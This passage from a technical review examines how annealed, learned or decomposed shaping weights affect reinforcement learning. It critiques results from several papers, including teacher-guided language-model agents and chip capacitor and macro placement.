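The obvious correction is to add Φ_t(s, a) back before choosing an action. With this change the agents learned the best policy despite the bad advice, but good advice now slowed them down. This happened because a greedy agent can avoid the expert's recommended action after trying it once. The shaping reward for that first move comes from the old potentials, which are all zero, so if the move earns no task reward, its shaped estimate stays at zero. The same move lowers Φ to −0.1 if Φ's step size is 0.1. Adding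 Φ back then gives the advised action a value of −0.1, while the untried actions are still at 0. Annealing can cause a similar mistake, because it also leaves the learner comparing estimates made under different potentials.

### Advice that fades from the choice of action

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The learner estimates Q from the task reward alone and Φ from the advice alone. It combines them only when it acts greedily, by picking the action with the highest

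Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

In PIES, the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, after which the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner. The reward never contains the advice, although *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes PIES as shrinking a shaping reward. Lowering ξ therefore leaves no offset in the values, and a replay buffer would hold no outdated shaped rewards. The advice still determines which data the agent collects, and Sarsa's estimates reflect the advised choices until ξ reaches zero.

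On the four-square grid, PIES found the best policy despite bad advice, but good advice sped it up only a little because plain Sarsa needs few episodes there. The benefit was clearer on two larger tasks, a 20 × 20 grid with advice to go right or down and a cart-pole task with advice to push the cart the way the pole leans. PIES learned faster than Sarsa on both, over 50 runs on the grid and 30 on cart-pole. The researchers tested bad advice only on the four-square grid.

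They also chose C to suit the advice. On the small grid the best values were 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make this choice in advance. Changing C also changes both how fast the advice decays and how much of it the agent gets in total. The values of ξ add up to 3 over the run with C = 5 and to 25.5 with C = 50, so the agent with the faster decay got less than an eighth as much advice.

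The experiments included no PIES agent with a constant ξ, but the DPBA agents are a rough substitute. Uncorrected DPBA, once its estimates have converged, picks the action with the highest Q − Φ, which is the PIES rule with ξ fixed at 1. Its failure on the small grid suggests that bad advice must not stay at full strength, but doesn't show that the advice has to fade gradually or reach zero. In the example above, turning back is worth 0.09 + ξ, so finishing is better at any constant ξ below 0.91.

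### Learning the weight from the task return

A preset schedule changes the shaping weight in the same way whether or not the shaping reward is helpful. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead learn a weight for the shaping reward that can differ for each state and action. Training alternates between two levels. The inner level uses PPO to improve the policy on the task reward plus the weighted shaping reward, and the outer level adjusts the weights to raise the resulting policy's task return.

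For the outer level, the program has to estimate how changing the weights would change the policy. Hu and colleagues tried three methods. One feeds the weights to the policy network as an input, which makes their effect easy to compute. The other two trace the weights' effect through the policy's updates, one through only the latest update and the other through all updates so far.

The first experiment used a helpful shaping reward in a cart-pole task where the only task reward was −1 when the pole fell. The shaping reward was 0.1 for each push in the direction of the lean. Each agent trained for 1.2 million steps, and the results are averages over 20 runs. In the version with discrete actions, PPO without shaping kept the pole up for about 170 of a possible 200 steps. With shaping, it kept the pole up for almost 200, whether the weight was learned or fixed at 1.

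In the version with continuous actions, all three methods raised the average shaping weight above its starting value of 1, and two of them reached 1.5 and 1.8. So when the shaping was helpful, maximising the task return within this training budget strengthened it rather than removing it.

The next experiment used a harmful shaping reward of −0.1 whenever the pole moved closer to upright. Agents with a fixed weight did badly throughout. With continuous actions, agents with learned weights ended at about 130 to 180 steps, and the best were close to PPO without shaping. They recovered by making the weights negative, which turned the penalty into a reward. This worked because the harmful signal was roughly the reverse of the helpful one. In another experiment, the shaping rewards were random numbers between −1 and 1, so changing their sign could not make them helpful. With discrete actions, the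 learned-weight agents in that experiment reached at most 150 steps, which was better than the other shaping methods but worse than the 170 that PPO reached without shaping.

In a further test, new agents started with the shaping weights from the harmful-reward experiment. They learned faster and ended with better policies than plain PPO. But those weights came from an earlier run of 1.2 million steps, which is a drawback if simulation takes a lot of computation.

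A single learned weight worked better than a separate weight for each state and action when the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. Separate weights were better only when the shaping reward was correct when the pole leaned right and wrong when it leaned left. A potential that is accurate in most of a task but overrates one region resembles this mixed case.

However, separate weights for each state would cause problems with a potential. In the corridor with side room D, suppose that γ = 0.9 and the program learns a weight of 0 at D and 1 everywhere else. The agent receives 0.31 for entering D, but the −0.45 for leaving is multiplied by zero. Going back and forth between B and D forever is then worth about 1.63 from B, while walking to G is worth 0.40. Like the cyclist, the agent would keep going around the loop until the outer level changed the weights in response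 to the low task return. Multiplying the potential itself by the weight avoids this, because D then has a potential of zero both when the agent enters and when it leaves.

Hu and colleagues also trained five simulated robots with a shaping reward that favoured low motor torque and so conflicted with moving well. On the one-legged Hopper, two of their methods did far better than a fixed weight over 10 runs. The robot's average torque first fell and then rose, so the agents followed the shaping reward for a while before the weights changed. That delay could be much longer in a task whose only reward is at a distant goal. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every policy it has tried has the same task return, which gives the outer level no information for adjusting the weights.

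### Changing the weight without disturbing the critic

When a preset or learned weight changes, the critic's estimates become outdated. A critic can avoid this by estimating the value of each reward component separately. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained one value estimate per component and used their weighted sum to improve the policy. Changing a weight then changes the sum, but the targets for the separate estimates change only if the policy does.

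They developed the method to help designers diagnose faulty agents. One use is to find a reward component that inhibits exploration and phase it in gradually. The weight rises in that case, but the same arithmetic applies when it falls. In the earlier example with actions A and B, the total for B would be correct as soon as β dropped, so the agent could switch to B without trying it again.

Separate estimates also let annealing remove what remains of a misleading potential without changing what the agent has learned about the task. State y from the Q-learning calculations is worth 0.2 but has a potential of 10. The step size is 0.1 and both estimates start at zero. After 24 visits, the task estimate is 0.18 and the shaping estimate is −9.2, so 0.8 of the potential remains. If β then drops from 1 to 0, the 0.8 disappears and the agent values y at 0.18. With a single combined estimate, the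 same drop left a plain estimate of −9.0.

Learning several estimates is harder than learning one. MacGlashan and colleagues compared versions of their method with ordinary SAC on eight control tasks. A straightforward version did clearly worse than SAC. The method matched SAC only after they changed how it combined its two critic networks and handled conflicts between the components' updates. They kept the components' weights constant, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of separate estimates during annealing.

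### Fading extra rewards

In *Vanishing Bias Heuristic-guided Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, a small study of a simulated moon lander, Li and Xiang (2023) added a penalty for being far from the landing pad or tilted. They reduced its weight by a fixed percentage every 10 iterations. Over 100 test landings, the success rate of a DQN rose from 63% without the penalty to 99% with it. One variant of DQN improved from 50% to 86%, but another fell from 98% to 90%. They did not train an agent with a constant penalty, so any benefit may have come from the penalty itself rather than its decay.

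*AlphaSAGE* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) did include a constant weight. It trains a generative flow network to build formulas that predict which stocks will rise. The network learns to produce each formula with a probability proportional to its reward. The main reward is the information coefficient, the correlation between a formula's predictions and the returns that follow. Two extra rewards are given, one for behaving like formulas of similar structure and one for differing from formulas already found. Their weights start at 1.0 and 0.3 and normally decline linearly.

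The table gives results for an index of 300 Chinese stocks from 2022 to 2024, after training on earlier years. The Sharpe ratio is the return per unit of volatility.

| Extra rewards | Information coefficient | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weights | 0.043 | 3.26% | 0.69 |
| Linear decay | 0.079 | 7.62% | 1.71 |
| Exponential decay | 0.075 | 7.56% | 1.69 |
| None | 0.070 | 5.58% | 1.25 |

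The last row comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, and that version also lacked a bonus for varied choices. Chen and colleagues repeated the linear version with five random seeds and found a mean information coefficient of 0.073 with a standard deviation of 0.004. This variation between seeds is too large to tell the two forms of decay apart, but it is far smaller than the gap between either of them and constant weights.

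They conclude that annealing helps. But constant weights also did much worse than no extra rewards (last row), which suggests a simpler explanation for most of the gap. At their starting weights, the extra rewards can outweigh the main one. Suppose two formulas have information coefficients of 0.08 and 0.02 and both score 0.5 on each extra reward. Their total rewards are 0.73 and 0.67, so the network should produce the better formula only 1.09 times as often as the other. With the extra weights at zero, it should produce the better formula four times as often. Decaying the weights fixes this, but a constant weight a tenth of the size might fix it too. The shaping here is not potential-based, and the extra rewards change what the network is supposed to learn.

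### Fading a teacher's guidance

In *Guide, Then Let Go*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more schedules, this time for language models that learn to act in text-based tasks: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). The student model made eight attempts at each task and learned from the differences in reward among them. This method gives the student no signal when all eight attempts fail, which happens often early in training.

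The guidance came from a second model, the teacher, which was smaller than the student but which the researchers had already trained on the same tasks. For each piece of text that the student produced, the guidance term was the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that text minus the logarithm of the student's. Training with this term makes the student more like the teacher, which helps while the teacher is better but limits the student later.

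Their adaptive weight follows the gap between the two:

λ = 1 − (student's recent success rate) / (teacher's success rate).

The recent rate is an average over the last five updates. Once the student catches up, the program switches the teacher off permanently. Over five tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, the adaptive weight had an average success rate of 64.8%, compared with 53.0% without a teacher and 39.1% with a constant weight of 1. The adaptive weight also had the highest average in two other pairings of teacher and student.

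A preset annealing method from earlier work was less reliable. It averaged 49.7%, 47.7% and 61.2% in the three pairings, while students without a teacher averaged 53.0%, 61.9% and 53.0%, so annealed guidance was worse than no guidance in two of the three. The method also reweights the guidance at individual turns, so these results can't be attributed to the schedule alone.

All students made the same number of attempts, but the teacher also had to be trained. For the student paired with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, Huang and colleagues also compared methods using equal compute, including the teacher's training. The adaptive method's success rate during training was still 13 to 18 percentage points higher than without a teacher.

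The adaptive rule would need changes before it could set the weight of a potential, because a designer's table of potentials has no success rate for the student to catch up with, as a teacher does. The designer would have to supply a target score, and a target that is too high would leave the guidance on for the whole run.

### Decay or simply less guidance

A weight that falls linearly from 1 to 0 averages one half, so a fair test of decay compares it with a constant weight of one half. Comparing it with a constant weight of 1 confounds the timing of the guidance with its amount. The next table shows how much this matters for the schedules that Huang and colleagues tested. It gives the sum of the weights over the 150 training updates and the mean success rate on three tests, all with the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and the 7-billion-parameter student. The means for no guidance and constant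 guidance come from their separate results on the same three tests.

| Weight on the teacher's guidance | Sum of weights | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.1% |
| Linear, zero after 20 updates | 9.5 | 68.3% |
| Linear, zero after 40 updates | 19.5 | 59.6% |
| Linear, zero after 60 updates | 29.5 | 63.3% |
| Linear, zero after 80 updates | 39.5 | 63.5% |
| Cosine, zero after 80 updates | 39.5 | 62.2% |
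| Full weight for 80 updates, then none | 80 | 57.2% |
| Constant | 150 | 45.0% |

Linear decay over 80 updates beat constant guidance by more than 18 points, but it also gave the student about a quarter as much guidance in total, which may account for some of the gain. Huang and colleagues did not test a constant weight of 0.26, which would have matched the total. Linear decay also beat full weight for 80 updates, but that comparison has the same problem because full weight gave twice as much guidance in total.

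The linear and cosine schedules over 80 updates are the only pair in the table with the same total weight, so only they isolate the shape of the decay. The linear schedule was better on the household tasks, the cosine schedule was better on shopping, and they tied on science. Overall they differ by 1.4 points. Each mean comes from 1,152 test episodes, so if the episodes are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points, and this pair gives no reason to prefer either shape.

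Differences between training runs add more uncertainty, because Huang and colleagues tested each trained model three times but did not repeat the training for these comparisons. The schedule over 40 updates scored 30% on the science tasks, while the ones over 20 and 60 updates scored 47% and 45%. A single unlucky training run seems a likelier explanation than a real weakness of the intermediate schedule. The adaptive weight averaged 69.7% on these three tests, 1.4 points above the best linear schedule, and this lead may also be due to chance. Its 5.8-point lead over a linear schedule that ended at the same updates is more substantial, but it still depends on one training run per schedule and task.

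The best evidence about timing comes from another of their experiments. They took eight student models at different stages of training on the household tasks and trained each one for 15 more updates, once with the teacher at a fixed weight and once without. Guidance raised the success rate by 14 points for a student 41 points behind the teacher and by 2 points for one 10 points behind, but lowered it by 21 points for one 10 points ahead. The weight and the number of updates were the same each time, so less total guidance can't explain why the benefit disappeared.

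This result supports removing a teacher that the student should outperform. It doesn't apply directly to potential-based shaping, because copying a weaker teacher conflicts with the task reward for as long as the copying lasts.

A direct test for potential-based shaping could use the same potential in three groups of agents. The shaping weight β would fall from 1 to 0 in one group, stay at 0.5 in another, and rise from 0 to 1 in the third. The average weight would be the same in all three, so any difference in final task return would have to come from the timing. Because the final β differs between groups, each run should end with enough training at β = 0 for the critics to adjust.

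## A reported application: placing capacitors and macros on chips

Yang annealed an ordinary potential-based shaping term while training agents to place capacitors on a chip. Yang argues that when training data is limited, strong early shaping can dominate the simulator's reward and draw the policy towards layouts with high potential but low simulator reward. To prevent this, Yang lowered β along a cosine curve. The shaped agents scored better than the unshaped ones. However, the paper's proof of policy invariance has a gap, which is another possible reason why a large β could mislead an agent.

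### One reward after 101 decisions

A decoupling capacitor is a small component that reduces noise in a chip's power supply. *DevFormer* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) treats the chip as a grid on which an agent places a fixed number of capacitors, one at a time. Some sites are off limits, including the probing port, where the simulator measures the result. The agent tries to lower the impedance at that port, which is how strongly the voltage there reacts to a change in current.

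In the larger of Yang's two versions, the grid has 25 × 25 sites and the agent places 101 capacitors. The first 100 moves earn no reward. After the last one, the simulator computes the impedance Z at a range of frequencies f, and the reward is the sum of

(|Z before| − |Z after|) / f,

multiplied by a constant. The paper reports this reward with its sign reversed, so a score of −17 is better than one of −10.

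Simulating every unfinished layout would give the agent earlier feedback, but it would take 101 compute-intensive calculations per episode instead of one. A potential takes much less computation.

### What the potential favours

The potential of a layout is

Φ = Σ exp(−α d(i, port)) − λ Σ exp(−α d(i, j)).

The first sum, over the capacitors, rewards placing them near the port, where they have the most effect. The second, over all pairs of capacitors, penalises clustering, because capacitors close together partly duplicate each other's effect. The distance d is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance, because the wires on a chip run in those two directions. Yang set λ to 0.5 and lowered β from 1 to 0 over 200 epochs of 1,000 layouts each.

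The balance between the two sums depends on the number of capacitors. Suppose each side of the chip has length 1, the port is in the middle and α is 1.5, the starting value in Yang's networks. With two capacitors on opposite sides of the port, the potential falls from 1.35 when each is 0.1 from the port to 0.83 when each is 0.5 away. But 101 capacitors form 5,050 pairs, so the clustering penalty far outweighs the reward for being near the port. The next table gives approximate values calculated from the formula.

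| Layout of 101 capacitors | Nearness to the port | Clustering penalty | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly around the port | 76 | −1,694 | −1,618 |
| Scattered at random | 49 | −1,010 | −961 |
| Lining the edge of the chip | 34 | −820 | −786 |

The layout with the highest potential has its capacitors as far from the port as possible. But *RL4CO* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of placement problem, reports that good placements are generally close to the probing ports.

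These values assume that the potential uses the same scaled coordinates as the network, which the paper doesn't specify. If the program measures distance in grid cells, the three potentials are about −30, −5 and −15. The scattered layout then has the highest potential, and the penalty still outweighs the reward for nearness. On either scale, the potentials of different layouts can differ by more than 17.4, the best task reward in the study.

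### The reported scores

Yang used REINFORCE to train the network from *DevFormer* and a modified version with a built-in assumption that sites influence each other less the further apart they are. All scores below come from the simulator on chips the agents had not trained on, so the shaping reward can't inflate them.

| Grid | Network | Without shaping | With annealed shaping | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
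| 10 × 10 | Original | −10.50 | −13.01 | 2.51 |
| 10 × 10 | Modified | −10.66 | −13.01 | 2.35 |
| 25 × 25 | Original | −10.53 | −13.34 | 2.81 |
| 25 × 25 | Modified | −15.70 | −17.40 | 1.70 |

On the larger grid, shaping improved the original network's score by 27% and the modified network's by 11%. Changing the network helped more than shaping did, with a gain of 5.17 before any shaping.

Each score comes from a single training run. *Symmetric Replay Training* (2023) gives a sense of how much such runs can vary. It trained the original network four times with a policy-gradient method on a similar task, and the rewards had a standard deviation of 0.96. If Yang's runs varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.35, and the gain of 1.70 could easily be chance. The average gain over the four comparisons is 2.34, with a standard error of about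 0.7, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. Yang's runs may also vary less because they were much longer, with 200,000 simulated layouts instead of 15,000.

The unshaped agents were a weak baseline. On a 10 × 10 grid with 20 capacitors, Kim and colleagues found that several reinforcement learning methods averaged rewards of only 9.6 to 9.8, while random search, which kept the best of 10,000 layouts for each chip, averaged 12.70. Kim and colleagues' own network, trained to imitate good layouts, averaged 12.88, and 12.95 when it placed 24 capacitors. Yang's shaped agents reached 13.01 with 25 capacitors, so shaping raised reinforcement learning from well below the alternatives to about their level.

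*Symmetric Replay Training* achieved a similar improvement without changing the reward, by also training the agent to reproduce its best layouts with the capacitors placed in a different order. This raised the average reward of one actor-critic method from 9.77 to 12.76. A gain of two or three points on this task therefore doesn't require potential-based shaping, with or without annealing.

The capacitor results don't separate the effect of annealing from that of shaping, because every shaped agent used the same cosine schedule. The experiments in Yang's appendix vary the network's structure and its decay rate, but none compares the schedule with a constant or linear weight.

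The reported agents may not have finished the schedule. The program tested each agent on separate validation chips every five epochs and kept the best version. If that version came from epoch 150, for example, β was still about 0.15 at that point. The paper does not say which epochs the kept versions came from.

### A proof about layouts that tie

Yang begins the proof with the usual cancellation, which leaves only the first and last potentials, and then compares two trajectories with the same start and end states. Shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so their order stays the same, and Yang concludes that the optimal policy does too.

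In capacitor placement, however, two trajectories end in the same state only if they fill the same sites in a different order. Kim and colleagues point out that the order has no effect on a layout's performance, so without discounting the two trajectories would earn the same return anyway. The choice that matters is between different layouts, and the proof doesn't cover it.

Different finished layouts generally have different potentials, so the agent's actions determine the terminal potential, which is the fault Grześ described. His remedy would set the potential of every finished layout to zero. Yang's formulas keep the terminal potential, and the proof ends with the remark that the shaping correction "depends only on the final layout". The code may still set it to zero, but the paper doesn't mention this.

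The paper lists no discount factor for these runs, though it does discuss the case γ = 1. An empty chip has a potential of zero, so an agent trained without discounting would maximise

task reward + βΦ(final layout).

Suppose the packed layout had a task reward 5 higher than the scattered one. In the scaled coordinates, its potential is 657 lower, so the agent would receive more reward for the scattered layout until β fell below about 0.008. On the cosine schedule, this happens around epoch 189 of 200. With distances in grid cells, the potential is about 25 lower, and the packed layout becomes the better choice around epoch 140. (A discount factor below 1 would shrink the last potential without removing it. With γ = 0.99, about 36% of it remains after 101 moves.)

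This fault could cause the problem Yang describes even if the agent's estimates had no error. Annealing would then help by removing a bias from the objective, as in the task with two endings. Setting the final potential to zero would have prevented that bias from the first epoch.

The fault may also be the reason shaping helped. With REINFORCE, correct shaping acts only as a baseline. If the program weights every move by the return of the whole episode, the earlier feedback that motivated the method would make no difference to training, because correct shaping rewards sum to zero when there is no discounting, as is the case here.

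Keeping the final potential, by contrast, gives the agent a second objective. Early in training it mostly learns to spread the capacitors out, and later it adapts to the simulator. This could be a useful start if spreading them out also lowers the impedance, at least compared with the layouts the unshaped agents found. But the benefit would come from temporarily changing the objective, not from policy invariance.

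A rerun with the final potential set to zero and the same cosine schedule could test this. If the gain disappeared, the changed objective would have caused it. If the gain remained, a second test could compare the schedule with a constant β, again with the final potential at zero. The limited-data explanation would gain support if the constant β did worse. A run on the larger grid took about six hours on one graphics card, so running the first test with five seeds for both networks would take about 60 hours.

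### Macro placement

Yang also used a potential for placing macros, which are large blocks such as memory banks. The goal is to minimise wirelength. To calculate it, the program takes half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle containing each group of connected terminals and adds up the results.

The test used one benchmark chip with 452 macros. The networks first learned from existing placements and then trained for 100 epochs with reinforcement learning. One of the methods was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples several attempts at a task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

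| Method | How it used the potential | Best wirelength |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Not used | 733,794 |
| Shifted action probabilities | Added to the network's action scores | 693,999 |
| GRPO | Not used | 748,241 |
| GRPO with shaping | Added to the reward | 751,804 |

The best result, 693,999, is 5.4% lower than plain REINFORCE's. It came from a method that adds a bonus to the network's score for each possible action, just before the program converts the scores into probabilities. With the weight of 0.1 that Yang used, raising an action's bonus by 1 multiplies its odds by about 1.1, which changes which placements the agent tries. The paper's summary describes the result as a gain from reward shaping, but the method doesn't change the reward, and the invariance theorem doesn't apply to it.

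Wirelength was 0.5% higher with the potential in the reward than without it. With only one run of each, this difference is too small to be evidence of harm, but the result shows no benefit.

There are also reasons to expect shaping to have little effect here. Because all attempts start from the same empty chip, shaping changes every attempt's total reward by the same amount if the final potential is zero and there is no discounting. GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average. If the program keeps the final potential, the extra reward favours layouts with connected macros close together, which is nearly the same as favouring a short wirelength. Yang shows that for two connected terminals a short distance apart, the potential is approximately a constant minus a multiple of the wirelength. This bias would do much less harm than one that spreads capacitors away from their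 port.

The paper compares a cosine schedule with a constant weight only for the method that shifted action probabilities. In these short runs, the cosine schedule had no advantage over a small constant, so Yang fixed the weight at 0.1. Yang writes in the main text that this weight decays, which contradicts the appendix. The comparison is only weak evidence against annealing a shaping reward, because the paper gives no scores for it and the weight multiplied a bonus on action scores instead of a reward.
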